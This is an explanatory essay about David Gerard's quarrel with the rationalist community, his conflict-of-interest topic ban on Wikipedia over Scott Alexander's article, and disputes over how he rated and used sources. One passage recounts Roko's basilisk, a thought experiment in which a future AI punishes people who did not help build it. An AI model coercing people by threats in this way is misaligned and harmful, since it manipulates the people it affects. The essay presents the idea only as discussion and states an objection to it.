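# Criticisms of David Gerard's approach and his replies

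## Who David Gerard is and how he fell out with the rationalists

David Gerard is an Australian writer and retired systems administrator who has published two books against cryptocurrency and has edited Wikipedia since its early years. He is one of the longest-standing critics of the rationalists, a community that grew around the website LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. He mocks both them and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Both groups worry a great deal about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Gerard does not share this worry. Some of their members accuse him of damaging their reputation by unfair means.

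The fullest account of the quarrel is *Reliable Sources* (2024), by the blogger TracingWoodgrains, a critic of Gerard. It follows Gerard's online life across three decades, using interviews with dozens of people and many old posts and edit logs. TracingWoodgrains wrote that he could not pretend to be neutral, since he had friends among the rationalists and had watched Gerard for years. Gerard declined to comment and suggested that TracingWoodgrains work from the public records. The passages quoted from those records are good evidence of what Gerard did and wrote, but TracingWoodgrains's explanations of Gerard's motives are much weaker evidence, and he marks some of them as impressions.

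### Wikis, bitcoin and AI

In the 1990s Gerard ran a website attacking the Church of Scientology. He began editing Wikipedia when it was still small. From 2004 until he resigned the role in July 2025, he was an administrator, one of the volunteers who can lock pages, delete articles and block other editors. By 2024 he had made more than 200,000 edits and had served on and off as the site's volunteer press contact in Britain. He and Elizabeth Sandifer, a fellow editor and close friend, also worked on an essay about "practical process", which warned Wikipedians against applying guidelines mechanically.

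In 2009 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that makes final rulings in disputes between editors, took away Gerard's access to other editors' IP addresses over a blog post in which, according to TracingWoodgrains, he had apparently published another blogger's personal information. Gerard accused the committee of libel. The Wikimedia Foundation's general counsel then pressed the committee to reconsider and to delete its record of the decision, and Gerard got a retraction.

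Gerard was also active on RationalWiki, which is separate from Wikipedia. A group of sceptics set it up in 2007 in response to Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia. Its volunteers criticise pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and fringe movements in a mocking tone that Wikipedia's editors would remove. Gerard joined about a year later and made more than 30,000 edits. An author note on the bookseller AbeBooks lists him as a board member of the RationalMedia Foundation, which hosts RationalWiki, and in an earlier version of his web page he called himself a volunteer spokesman for both Wikipedia and RationalWiki.

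Gerard became more widely known for his criticism of cryptocurrency. He first attacked bitcoin in writing in June 2011 and later expanded his case into *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017). *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covered Facebook's failed attempt to create a currency. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, told readers not to be put off by the first book's joke title and praised its research as thorough. TracingWoodgrains is less impressed, and points out that a bitcoin cost about $6 when Gerard started mocking it and $50,000 by 2024. The rise counts against anyone who expected an early collapse, but it does little to show that Gerard was wrong about the people selling cryptocurrency. TracingWoodgrains agrees that scoundrels have filled the industry for most of its existence.

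*About the author* (Gerard, 2017), which Gerard updated in April 2026, now lists a third project, Pivot to AI, a blog sceptical of AI with a daily YouTube channel. He was already co-editing it as a newsletter in October 2024, when the podcaster Stilgherrian had him as a guest on *The 9pm AI Just Doesn’t Work with David Gerard (#NotAllAI)* (2024).

### LessWrong and the fear of AI

Yudkowsky launched LessWrong in 2009 to gather people who wanted to reason better. He wrote a very long series of essays, the "Sequences", and members went on to discuss cognitive biases, probability, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong* calls the site a "partially moderated community blog". Users voted posts and comments up and down.

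Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He then came to fear that a powerful, carelessly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he turned to slowing AI down and working out how to make it share human values. Anyone who accepts his premise will find it hard to rank another problem above this one, because everybody's life depends on solving it. Effective altruists, whose movement Yudkowsky advocated early on, compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour can do, so some of them arrived at the same priority.

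Outsiders have judged all this very differently. In Freethought Blogs' *Effective Altruism* (2020), a sceptic who had always kept away from the rationalists concluded that their legacy, effective altruism, was better than that of the sceptical or New Atheist movements. Fewer outsiders have examined the rationalists' ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, recommended Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* because Chivers was nearly the only outsider he knew of who had asked whether the rationalists were right, while others rated them "from quirky to offensive".

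### A regular on LessWrong

Gerard took an interest in LessWrong before he joined it. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates RationalWiki's page on the site to 4 May 2010. In his early text for that page, Gerard praised Yudkowsky's work as "very thought-provoking" but complained of a personality cult. Paul Crowley, a friend and a rationalist, talked him into posting on LessWrong that October. Over the next few years he read every post in the main section of the site and wrote more than three thousand comments, which TracingWoodgrains describes as mostly earnest and free of snark. He repeatedly remarked on how clever the users were, and wrote that LessWrong "knocks [Wikimedia] into the shade" as a place to meet people smarter than himself.

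He also complained about Wikipedia there. He wrote that it was absurd for its editors to count newspapers as reliable sources, since anyone a newspaper had ever quoted would laugh in horror at the idea. TracingWoodgrains now quotes the remark against him.

Gerard presented RationalWiki to LessWrong's users as an affectionate tease. *RationalWiki's take on LW*, a thread that LordSnow (2012) opened that May, shows that many of them did not take it that way. The user Vladimir_M wrote that RationalWiki's authors assumed the mainstream academic view to be correct, or on political subjects the respectable centre-left one, and treated every serious dissenter as a crank or an extremist. He allowed that this works for physics, but argued that where the universities themselves are biased, the wiki's authors end up defending the bias. Gerard replied that the site probably looked ideological only to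 an American libertarian. He asked for examples, preferably from its better articles, admitting that there was plenty of rubbish. Vladimir_M chose the article on pseudoscience, objecting that it treated peer review as an essential part of science although journals had widely imposed it only after the Second World War. LessWrong's voters gave Vladimir_M's three main comments 43, 52 and 53 points, and Gerard's two replies to him 0 and 1.

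Gerard stayed polite throughout a substantive disagreement about how far an amateur should defer to expert consensus. He deferred a good deal. After a long talk with Crowley about cryonics, he concluded that he would sign up only if it became socially normal, and he described himself as extremely conservative about adopting new ideas. On LessWrong, where people prided themselves on following arguments to odd conclusions, this was close to admitting a fault.

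### The basilisk and neoreaction

Two subjects came to represent, for Gerard, what was wrong with LessWrong. One was Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the user Roko posted on 23 July 2010. In it, a future superintelligent AI does so much good that more people die with every year of delay in building it. Such an AI would want people in the past to have hurried. It cannot reach back in time, but it could follow a policy of punishing those who knew that it might one day exist and did not help to create it. People who foresaw this policy might then help build it out of fear. The threat applies only to those who have thought about it, so it is named after the basilisk, a mythical beast that kills whoever meets its gaze. An obvious objection is that the AI, once it exists, gains nothing by carrying out the punishment.

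Yudkowsky deleted the post, and has since disputed outsiders' accounts of his reasons. TracingWoodgrains writes that most users thought about the basilisk for a moment and moved on. But Gerard called the affair "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" soon after it happened, and from early 2013 he worked on a RationalWiki article about it, returning to it hundreds of times over the years.

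The other subject was neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement that began with the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug from 2007, described progressivism as a virus and called for a return to hierarchy and unitary rule. *The Dark Enlightenment*, a neoreactionary text, presents a 2009 debate as a milestone. In that debate, the investor Peter Thiel announced that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible".

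In the 2012 thread, another user explained Yarvin's theory that modern liberalism descends from Puritanism. Gerard said that life was too short to read Yarvin, but then read part of the post anyway. He replied that Yarvin had found a similarity between two sets of attitudes, which did not prove that one descended from the other, because people are much the same in every age and their attitudes recur.

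There were some ties between neoreactionaries and rationalists. Yarvin occasionally commented on Overcoming Bias, LessWrong's predecessor, and Michael Anissimov, who had worked for years at Yudkowsky's AI institute, came out as a neoreactionary after leaving it in 2012. But Yudkowsky thought people should block neoreactionaries and delete their comments, and Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of their claims. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard found the rebuttal far too calm and charitable towards them.

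### The break

Gerard had said all along what annoyed him about LessWrong. He thought it had too much jargon and too many posts that made sense only to readers who already believed in one particular version of the coming machine superintelligence. The site's maxim that "politics is the mind-killer" was supposed to keep party quarrels out, but he thought it shielded users' libertarian assumptions from challenge. He objected most to the talk about race and IQ, which a few users raised from time to time. When someone brought it up at a LessWrong meetup, he decided not to go to another. In the summer of 2013 he complained of "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the site, and by early 2014 he found much of it "utterly offputting and repellent".

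Gerard stopped being a regular that year. In August 2014 he argued with Yudkowsky about the basilisk, and Yudkowsky accused him of a pattern of malicious lying and asked people not to take Gerard's word for things. Activity on LessWrong was declining at the time. By 2015, according to the EA Forum, it had fallen to a fraction of its peak, and it recovered only after a relaunch in late 2017.

TracingWoodgrains tells the story as a failed romance, with Gerard as the vindictive ex, and places the turning point on Wikipedia. In August 2013 Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had passed secret documents to WikiLeaks, announced her gender transition. Another editor renamed her article at once, and after a brief fight over the title Gerard locked the page to everyone except administrators. The Arbitration Committee admonished him and barred him from using his administrator tools on pages about transgender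 issues. It banned Sandifer from the site after she published details about the identity of an editor on the other side. TracingWoodgrains believes Gerard felt betrayed and from then on treated Wikipedia's procedures as a weapon.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Gerard had started on the basilisk article months before the Manning dispute, and he complained about racists and sexists a couple of weeks before it. TracingWoodgrains concedes in his conclusion that the change may have begun sooner. Gerard's own reason, that he could not stand the company, is enough to explain why he left. It explains less well why he kept writing about the rationalists for a decade afterwards, and his critics offer little beyond guesses about his character to explain that.

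### How Wikipedia settles disputes

Much of that later writing was on Wikipedia, which has no editor-in-chief and lets almost anyone change an article. The software keeps every version and records which account made each change, so outsiders can check who did what. Editors who disagree argue on the article's talk page. If that fails, they can go to a noticeboard, where other volunteers try to reach a consensus. The Arbitration Committee takes the cases that nobody else has managed to settle.

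Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, an article should cover the significant views on its subject fairly and in proportion. Editors find those views in "reliable sources", meaning publications they accept as support for a statement. They discuss frequently cited publications one by one and mark each green if they trust it, yellow if they are unsure, or red if they distrust it. The worst are "deprecated" and marked dark red, and editors may cite them only in exceptional cases. The best-known decision came in 2017, against the *Daily Mail*. Once editors have agreed that a publication is unreliable, any of them can delete citations to it on sight, often without having to argue the case again.

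Wikipedia also has a rule on conflicts of interest, which are outside relationships with a subject that should keep an editor from writing about it. Employment counts, and so does a serious dispute with a person, whether on Wikipedia or elsewhere. The rule applies even if the edits are accurate. Editors can enforce it with a topic ban, which forbids someone to edit on a named subject. Gerard has been under a topic ban concerning Scott Alexander since 2021. Editors can also petition to recall an administrator, who must then win a new vote of confidence to keep the role. Gerard resigned after editors opened such a petition against him.

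His critics say he edited Wikipedia articles about people he was openly feuding with. They accuse him of handling sources in bad faith, especially by giving his own views to friends and journalists and then using what they published as independent support. They also say he ridicules opponents instead of answering them and dismisses AI risk without having examined the case for it.

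## The charge of conflict of interest on Wikipedia

The best evidence Gerard's critics have comes from one article, the Wikipedia page about Scott Alexander. Alexander, a psychiatrist whose surname is Siskind, wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names and tried, with mixed success, to keep his surname private.

### The New York Times affair

In June 2020 Alexander deleted the blog because a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, who was planning an article about it, had found out his surname and meant to print it. *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quoted Alexander's explanation that he hadn't "always done great" at secrecy but had at least kept his name out of the *Times*. According to TracingWoodgrains, he wanted secrecy because he had received death threats and unhappy readers had called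 his workplace. Like many psychiatrists, he also wanted his patients to know little about his life outside work.

The reporter was Cade Metz, who years earlier had written critically about Wikipedia's internal quarrels, including Gerard's. TracingWoodgrains calls Metz an old rival of Gerard's, but Gerard was glad to help him on the subject of Alexander.

Gerard began editing Alexander's Wikipedia page the day after the announcement and soon became the most active editor of both the page and its discussion page. According to TracingWoodgrains, he first cut most of the material unrelated to the quarrel with the *Times*. The quarrel had itself become news, and Gerard repeatedly tried to keep out articles that criticised the newspaper. When he could not remove one from the *National Review*, a conservative magazine, he added its least flattering lines about Alexander, noting that other editors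 had defended the source.

These edits are weaker evidence than they seem, because editors often trim biographies, and one who loses an argument over a source may fairly quote from it. Another edit is harder to explain innocently. A few days after the announcement, Gerard added a reference to an obscure academic paper, apparently on AI safety, that Alexander had published under his real name. The reference was repeatedly removed, and by TracingWoodgrains's account Gerard restored it half a dozen times. Anyone who followed it would have found Alexander's surname, and Wikipedia's policy is to prefer leaving out a name that the subject wants to conceal.

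TracingWoodgrains believes Gerard added the paper to put Alexander's name on Wikipedia. He quotes no admission from Gerard, but it is hard to think of another reason, since hardly anyone had noticed the paper and Gerard has never cared much for its subject. In Gerard's favour, Alexander had signed the paper himself and had admitted to being careless with his name. But a name that a determined searcher can find is still much more private than one on Wikipedia.

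Alexander eventually quit his job, rearranged his life to limit the damage and published his surname himself. The *Times* published its article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", in February 2021. It still caused resentment three years later, when ZMD asked the reporter a series of critical questions in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*.

Gerard was pleased with the article and described his part in it on other websites. "i sent Metz SO MUCH material for that NYT SlateStarCodex article", he wrote, adding that he could still see traces of it in the published version. He also said he had encouraged Metz to use Alexander's real name. He had wanted a harsher piece and suspected that Metz had too, but he called this one "good enough" and said every phrase in it had several sources.

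Aaronson, one of Alexander's defenders, conceded most of that last point. In *A grand anticlimax*, he did not accuse the *Times* of making false statements, but complained that the article "constantly insinuates nefarious beliefs and motives" through its word choices and omissions. If he was right, readers needed the replies to judge the article. Gerard was working to keep replies off the Wikipedia page. When another editor listed responses from *The Hill*, *Reason*, *Quillette*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the journalists Matthew Yglesias and Cathy Young, Gerard answered that "zero" of them were reliable sources, so Wikipedia could not use them. He seems to have been wrong about *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that Wikipedia's editors still counted as reliable in 2024, over his objections.

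### The rule and Gerard's defence

During the argument that followed, someone pointed Gerard to the rule on conflicts of interest. It applies to an editor in "a significant controversy or dispute with another individual", on Wikipedia or off it, and to "an avowed rival of that individual". Such an editor "should not edit that person's biography or other material about that person".

The rule requires a dispute, so an editor doesn't break it merely by disliking the person he writes about, as plenty presumably do. In this case, the public controversy was over whether a newspaper should print a man's surname. The man had asked it not to, and Gerard had urged the reporter to go ahead. Gerard was also the most active editor of the man's Wikipedia biography, and he had cut it down until it was mostly about that controversy. He was taking part in the dispute he was describing to Wikipedia's readers,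 which is about as clear a breach of the rule as possible.

It does not matter who was right about the name. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, once told another editor in an unrelated quarrel that "the mere fact that you have a conflict with him" was reason enough to step away from the article, and that whether Wales believed the editor's side of the story was irrelevant.

Gerard denied having a conflict of interest and called the claim bizarre. He told his accusers to "stop casting aspersions", Wikipedia's phrase for accusing an editor of misconduct without evidence. He asked them for "diffs", which are links to individual edits, and asked how each one showed a conflict.

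This demand has some merit, because anyone can check an edit, while searching for someone's activity elsewhere on the internet can easily turn into harassment or expose a person who edits under a pseudonym. But Gerard edited under his own name, and the most damaging evidence from outside Wikipedia was his own account of what he had done. The rule also explicitly covers disputes off the site. If his accusers had cited only diffs, they would have had to leave out his dealings with Metz.

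Several editors defended him, including three whom TracingWoodgrains describes as long-time allies. One of them, Loki, argued that a conflict under the rule would have to be two-sided. The worry behind this is reasonable, because if one person's hostility were enough, a politician could get rid of a critical editor by attacking him. But someone can be an "avowed rival" of a person who never responds, and Gerard did get responses. TracingWoodgrains describes an exchange from about 2014 in which Alexander objected that Gerard kept smearing him on distorted and invented grounds.

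The other two, NorthBySouthBaranof and XOR'easter, argued against a ban whether or not there was a conflict. NorthBySouthBaranof wrote that sanctions "are supposed to be preventive, not punitive". XOR'easter thought that assuming good faith meant not jumping to the conclusion that Gerard would look for a loophole. These arguments would have been stronger if Gerard had accepted that he ought to stay away from the page, but he had just insisted that there was no conflict, which gave him no reason to stop.

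### The topic ban

The discussion looked likely to end in a warning at most. Then Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, read it and swore at everyone. Wugapodes wrote that, judging by the discussion, Gerard had called Alexander a neo-Nazi, contributed significantly to a newspaper article that others described as a hit piece, and then used Wikipedia to push his own view despite a conflict of interest "obvious to anyone with eyes". Wugapodes asked what was wrong with a community that could manage only a warning. The ban passed, and TracingWoodgrains treats the outburst as the turning point.

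Wikipedia's public log of editing restrictions lists the ban under 7 March 2021. Gerard may not edit "content related to Scott Siskind, broadly construed". The community of editors imposed the ban at a noticeboard, without the involvement of the Arbitration Committee. The ban has no end date, but the community can lift it in a new discussion.

The ban covers more than the biography, since articles on other subjects can also contain material about Alexander. It is broader than a ban in the same log from May 2018, when the community stopped another editor from editing the page about the British politician George Galloway. That entry classifies the case as a conflict of interest and allows the editor to keep requesting changes on the article's talk page. Gerard's entry contains no such allowance and gives no reason for the ban. His accusers had argued mainly from the conflict of interest, so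 most of the community's case probably rested on that, but the log does not record a finding that he acted in bad faith.

TracingWoodgrains writes that, as far as he knows, Gerard never responded to the ban and went on removing citations to sources that Wikipedia distrusts, but he does not accuse Gerard of breaking the ban. He says the ban came after "seven years of tendentious edits", which counts edits to Alexander's page together with edits to other articles, especially the one about LessWrong. The campaign on Alexander's page that led to the ban lasted less than nine months.

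### Other people's articles

It is less clear how far the charge extends beyond Alexander, because the rule covers disputes with particular people, not dislike of a movement. TracingWoodgrains gives several more examples. Gerard tried to get Wikipedia's article on Kelsey Piper deleted when Piper, an effective altruist, was becoming known as a journalist at Vox. He put warnings about notability and promotional language on the page of Diana Fleischman, an evolutionary biologist and effective altruist, and in 2023 did the same to the page of the rationalist writer Aella.

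TracingWoodgrains thinks that Gerard opposes people around the rationalists by reflex. Perhaps he does, but the essay does not establish that he had a personal quarrel with Piper, Fleischman or Aella. The nearest thing to one is that Piper once tried to improve RationalWiki's article on effective altruism, and a user other than Gerard undid those changes. Wikipedia's editors also routinely discuss whether minor public figures like these three deserve articles.

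The page about Brendan Eich, a co-founder of the software organisation Mozilla, is a similar case. Eich had donated money in 2008 to a campaign against gay marriage, and in 2014 he stepped down soon after becoming Mozilla's chief executive. Gerard edited his page nineteen times in the first few months of that year, expanding the account of the controversy and removing older links about Eich's technical work. Later he fought to have opposition to same-sex marriage listed among the things Eich was known for. These edits may well have been unbalanced, which would breach Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but calling them a conflict of interest would require evidence of a dispute between the two men.

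Gerard once deleted the article about Émile Torres, who is now among effective altruism's harshest critics, and locked the title so that only administrators could restore it. TracingWoodgrains mentions this in a footnote and takes it as a sign that Gerard was fed up with Torres at the time. Gerard wrote in a note on a related edit that Wikipedia had just deleted the article for the fourth time, so he may only have been carrying out a routine decision. Either way, the deletion fits poorly with the idea that he sorts people simply by whether they are for or against the rationalists.

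### Earlier sanctions and the recall petition

The Arbitration Committee had sanctioned Gerard twice before, withdrawing his access to editors' IP addresses in 2009 and limiting his use of administrator tools in 2013 after the Manning dispute.

Unlike the 2013 case, the 2009 case might bear on how Gerard treated opponents outside Wikipedia, because it grew out of a quarrel with an Australian political blogger, but people disagree about what he did. *Discussion Report And Miscellaneous Articulations* (Hiding, Dank and Pretzels, 2009), published in Wikipedia's newspaper, the Signpost, said he was accused of obtaining private content with the IP tool and posting it on his blog. The Register's *Wikisupremes eject UK Wikispokesman from inner circle* (2009) described the accusation as spreading private user data.

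A LessWrong reader who followed the links in TracingWoodgrains's essay gave a milder version of events. Gerard had mentioned publicly that he had once investigated the blogger for using multiple accounts on Wikipedia. The blogger sent him a politely threatening email, and Gerard published it, including its technical headers. In this version, the private details came from that email. In the leaked emails, committee members do complain that Gerard had boasted about an old investigation, but they seem more exasperated with a colleague who kept embarrassing them than intent on exposing a serious abuse.

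Gerard remained an administrator for more than four years after the topic ban. Editors opened a petition against him under Wikipedia's administrator recall procedure, which they are supposed to use only after trying other ways to settle a dispute. He resigned in July 2025, so he never faced a new vote.

Gerard's resignation came a year after the essay, but it is not an admission about his treatment of Alexander or the rationalists. He had quarrelled with editors for years over other things, chiefly his mass removal of citations, and he had kept the role after the topic ban in 2021. His critics therefore need other evidence for the charge of conflict of interest.

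### The argument over motive

TracingWoodgrains attributes Gerard's conduct to a grudge, writing that Gerard had come to loathe Alexander and jumped at the chance to reveal his name. TracingWoodgrains also had a personal stake. The most direct inspiration for his essay, he wrote, was Gerard's boast of having supplied background for a harsh *Guardian* article about a conference that TracingWoodgrains had attended. He had also wondered for years when Gerard would turn on him. He defended writing the essay despite this, arguing that hardly anyone in a position to write the story could be neutral about it, and that otherwise nobody would write it. Gerard did not think that commenting would be "any sort of productive use of my time".

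Readers on the EA Forum, where TracingWoodgrains reposted the essay, mostly praised it. One said it matched their limited experience of Gerard as an editor, including cases where they had agreed with his edits. Another thought it understated the links between LessWrong and neoreaction. The sharpest objections came from LessWrong readers who had no wish to defend Gerard. One stopped partway through to complain about the psychologising, objecting that readers were being invited to accept a neat story about Gerard's thinking when the true story might involve something in his offline life that no archive of posts and edits would show.

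TracingWoodgrains replied that the disputed passage began with "My impression is", and that he documents his facts and marks his opinions as opinions. He had gone through thousands of Gerard's comments and a vast number of his edits before settling on an interpretation. He also defended telling it as a story, since few people would have finished a dry list of edits. He saw nothing dishonest in using rhetoric to support the truth.

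Other readers answered that they did not object to good storytelling. One had dealt with Gerard on the blogging site Tumblr around 2016 to 2018, found him baffling, and hoped the essay would explain him, but was just as mystified after reading all of it. This reader considered the facts about Gerard's editing thorough and valuable, but said the claims about his inner life seemed to come from nowhere, and that ordinary magazine journalism would have had to connect the two. TracingWoodgrains thanked the reader and said he would try to do this better in future.

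The critics were right about the conflict of interest. Gerard's edits to Alexander's page are consistent with a grudge, but equally consistent with a sincere belief that Alexander was making far-right ideas respectable and that the public ought to know who he was. Someone who believed that would also have sent material to the *Times*, and it isn't improper for a critic to help a reporter. Gerard may have had both motives, as people in long feuds often do.

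Bad faith, meaning insincerity, does not depend on which motive was stronger. The best evidence for it is Gerard's answer to the complaint. He demanded proof from Wikipedia that he was in conflict with Alexander, although he had helped a reporter with a critical article about Alexander and had urged that reporter to print the name. He may honestly have thought that what he did elsewhere was none of Wikipedia's business. But he had been an administrator for more than sixteen years and, by TracingWoodgrains's account, had helped to write the policy, so he almost certainly knew that it covered disputes off the site. Another editor had also just quoted the rule to him.

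## The dispute over his use of sources

Gerard holds a strict version of Wikipedia's view of sources, which is that an encyclopedia should repeat what reliable sources have published and leave out whatever they have all ignored. He wrote that if something is not in a reliable source, "then the real world didn't care".

The best argument for this rule is that strangers write Wikipedia, many of them under pseudonyms, and nobody can check what they know. If they had to decide what was true, every dispute would go to whoever could argue longest. They can more easily agree on what a newspaper or journal has printed. The rule also holds back companies and enthusiasts who would like to write their own entries. After TracingWoodgrains's essay appeared, a LessWrong commenter made a similar point, writing that Wikipedia does no investigating of its own and reflects the majority view in academia and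 journalism, so it is wrong whenever they are. The commenter said this was "by design" and thought such errors were fairly rare, though more common than the site's defenders admit.

Another reader objected that the design fails once editors can manipulate the choice of sources. Under the rule, editors argue about which publications count rather than what is true, and Gerard has taken part in dozens of those arguments.

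He used to be much more critical of the rule. The essay on practical process that he worked on with Sandifer criticised editors who took the guideline on reliable sources "as robotic instructions, regardless of damage to the articles", or used it as a bludgeon against opponents. On LessWrong, along with his jibe about newspapers, he wrote that Wikipedia had "evolved its own epistemology of where knowledge comes from". He may have changed his mind, and he could consistently think that newspapers are often wrong but still better than an anonymous editor's judgement. The earlier warning about gutted articles is harder to explain, because it describes the kind of editing he later took up.

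### Removal in bulk

According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard made more than fifty thousand edits in about five years to remove material cited to sources that Wikipedia's editors distrust. One such source is the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative online newspaper that publishes both tabloid stories and serious investigations. Wikipedia's editors discussed it three times, with about a dozen people taking part. Most gave an opinion without evidence, although one cited two articles from the fact-checking site Snopes. Based on those discussions, Wikipedia treats the paper as generally unreliable. Gerard then removed material cited to it from dozens of articles within a few minutes.

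At that speed he can't have weighed each case. He replies that he didn't need to, because editors had already judged the source and anyone who wanted to keep a statement could find a better citation. This is reasonable for an accusation against a living person, but less so for opinions and film reviews, which he and other editors also remove, arguing that they give the source undue weight. A critic's review is good evidence of what the critic thought of a film, even if the newspaper's reporting is poor.

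Other editors complained about the removals several times, to administrators and on talk pages. Each time, Gerard defended the practice and generally carried on with it during the argument, which petered out. In one case another administrator, Sandstein, pushed to ban an editor for criticising Gerard's judgement too often. TracingWoodgrains thinks Gerard wore people out. Many editors may also have agreed with Gerard, or at least preferred a crude clean-up to none.

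Other editors agreed with Gerard more readily about cryptocurrency, and supported his strictness in deleting material that relied on the industry's own press, much of it little better than promotion. They decided that coverage in CoinDesk, one of the best-known trade sites, should not by itself show that a subject deserved an article, and that mainstream publications were preferable. Gerard was no more neutral about bitcoin than about the rationalists, but editors didn't have to share his opinion of it to distrust publications that depend on the industry for income and so have an obvious reason to flatter it.

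### Rating the outlets

His critics also say that he rates publications by their politics. HuffPost, a left-leaning news site, is an awkward case for him. He had added the line "The truth is not in them" to its RationalWiki article, but on Wikipedia he called it "a perfectly normal" news organisation and was surprised that anyone wanted to rate its political coverage lower than the rest. HuffPost may have improved, or he may never have meant a line on a mocking website as a considered verdict. By 2024, other editors were undecided about HuffPost's political coverage but trusted it on other subjects.

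PinkNews, which covers gay and transgender issues, did better. An editor called gnu57 listed its failures, including false reports that the Scottish politician Joanna Cherry was under investigation for homophobia and that Israel's health minister had called the coronavirus a divine punishment for homosexuality. PinkNews retracted the Cherry story only after she turned to lawyers. Gerard answered that editors had looked into such complaints and found that PinkNews handled them "in an exemplary fashion". If gnu57's account is right, that is a generous description of a retraction made under legal pressure. Gerard later pushed successfully for a fully reliable rating, although the discussion had ended with advice to use the site with caution.

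Gerard was less forgiving of *Quillette*, a magazine that publishes critics of progressive orthodoxy. He called it "editorially incompetent", accused it of publishing hoaxes and wanted Wikipedia to ban it. Editors agreed that it was unreliable but have not deprecated it. He also advised "extreme caution" with *Reason*, based entirely, according to TracingWoodgrains, on issues nearly fifty years old. Editors disagreed and kept it on the reliable list. Gerard was therefore willing to overlook fairly recent mistakes at PinkNews while holding half-century-old ones against *Reason*, which is hard to explain except by his sympathies.

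The wider pattern is less clear. Nearly everyone agreed with him about far-right sites such as *Taki's Magazine*, and Wikipedia also came to treat the journalist Bari Weiss's publication, *The Free Press*, as unreliable. He had said that he would look for another source if it reported that the sky was blue. In the two cases where editors overruled him, HuffPost's politics and *Reason*, his own rating would have favoured the left. That fits the accusation, but there are only two cases, and a hostile critic picked the examples.

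The consensus is also not a fully independent check on Gerard, since he helped make it. TracingWoodgrains names several editors who regularly took his side, but says they didn't need to conspire, because people who enjoy arguing about sources on Wikipedia tend to have similar views.

### The article about LessWrong

The more serious accusation is circular sourcing, in which a claim seems to have independent support but its sources lead back to the person making it. The main example is Wikipedia's article about LessWrong. Gerard warned LessWrong users in March 2014 that having a Wikipedia article was "a curse", but some wrote a short one anyway. That July, the magazine *Slate* published a piece about Roko's basilisk. Gerard began editing the article about LessWrong two days later, and eventually made more edits and added more content than anyone else.

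Much of Gerard's editing could pass as ordinary maintenance. In 2015 he removed a block of praise, saying that an article "should not read like publicity material". He also fought to keep a statement implying that LessWrong had banned talk of the basilisk for five years. He lost that dispute, but restored the statement six months later. When a new team relaunched LessWrong in 2018, he deleted the news because no reliable source had covered it.

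In mid-2016 Gerard turned to neoreaction. He had a source he had not influenced, a TechCrunch article about the movement, which noted in passing that neoreactionaries "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong". TracingWoodgrains calls this accurate. Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had long contained a similar passing remark. Gerard stopped another editor from deleting it, then stopped the same editor from listing more common topics alongside it, asking for reliable sources on those topics. He claimed that neoreaction was one of the two things LessWrong was known for in the wider world.

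His friend Sandifer was meanwhile finishing *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book of essays whose title piece discusses Yudkowsky, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. Gerard advertised its fundraising campaign that May and wrote that he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". In the book, Sandifer thanks Gerard for pointing out sources and cites the RationalWiki article on the basilisk, of which Gerard was the main author. In September Adam Riggio, a friend of Sandifer's, published an essay about the book in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*. Gerard added the essay to Wikipedia's article in support of the link between LessWrong and neoreaction, describing it as one of several more reliable sources.

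All of those steps are on record, several of them in Gerard's own words. TracingWoodgrains also suggests that Gerard helped with the book to get his opinions into a citable source, and that he and Sandifer got Riggio to write about it. He offers no direct evidence for either claim. People help friends with books for many reasons, and authors' friends often review their books. Riggio may also have reached his own conclusions after reading the book.

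But the essay was not independent of Gerard, because it discussed a book he had helped to research. An editor who checked the citation would have seen no connection between the essay's writer and Gerard. The essay was also a poor source for the claim, because the book doesn't try to establish the connection between the topics. *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an Eruditorum Press post defending the book, calls it self-evident that one can move between these topics and denies that the book's purpose is to prove it.

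Gerard later cited two news articles. One, in the right-wing American site Breitbart, traced neoreaction to comments on LessWrong. The other, in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, made the same connection. TracingWoodgrains guesses that both drew on RationalWiki or something else by Gerard, but acknowledges that this is only a guess. He asked the two Breitbart writers; one did not remember, and the other had not replied. The German editors told him that two editors and a proofreader had read the article before publication, but that the notes for it no longer existed. Breitbart is still a surprising choice for someone as particular about sources as Gerard, and it suggests that he relaxed his standards for a claim he liked.

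He treated a survey of LessWrong's users in the opposite way. After someone objected that neoreaction was unpopular on the site, Gerard added the survey, in which fewer than 2% of users called themselves neoreactionaries. He later questioned its reliability several times, then deleted it while giving neoreaction its own section, which left readers with no figure showing how few neoreactionaries there were. He also replaced a citation showing that Yudkowsky hated reactionaries with one to Riggio's essay, which let him quote Riggio's remark that Yudkowsky had many reactionary fans despite finding their politics disgusting.

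### How close LessWrong was to neoreaction

None of this makes the connection false. According to Eruditorum Press, many former participants recalled "a significant chunk of the community that was vocally neoreactionary", and a larger group willing to take such ideas seriously. The post refers readers to a podcast with Gerard for the details, so it is not independent of him either. But old LessWrong threads support part of this account. In one thread, users argued over whether posts about neoreactionary ideas would damage the site's reputation, and one user asked why a community should avoid subjects that interested it just because outsiders might disapprove.

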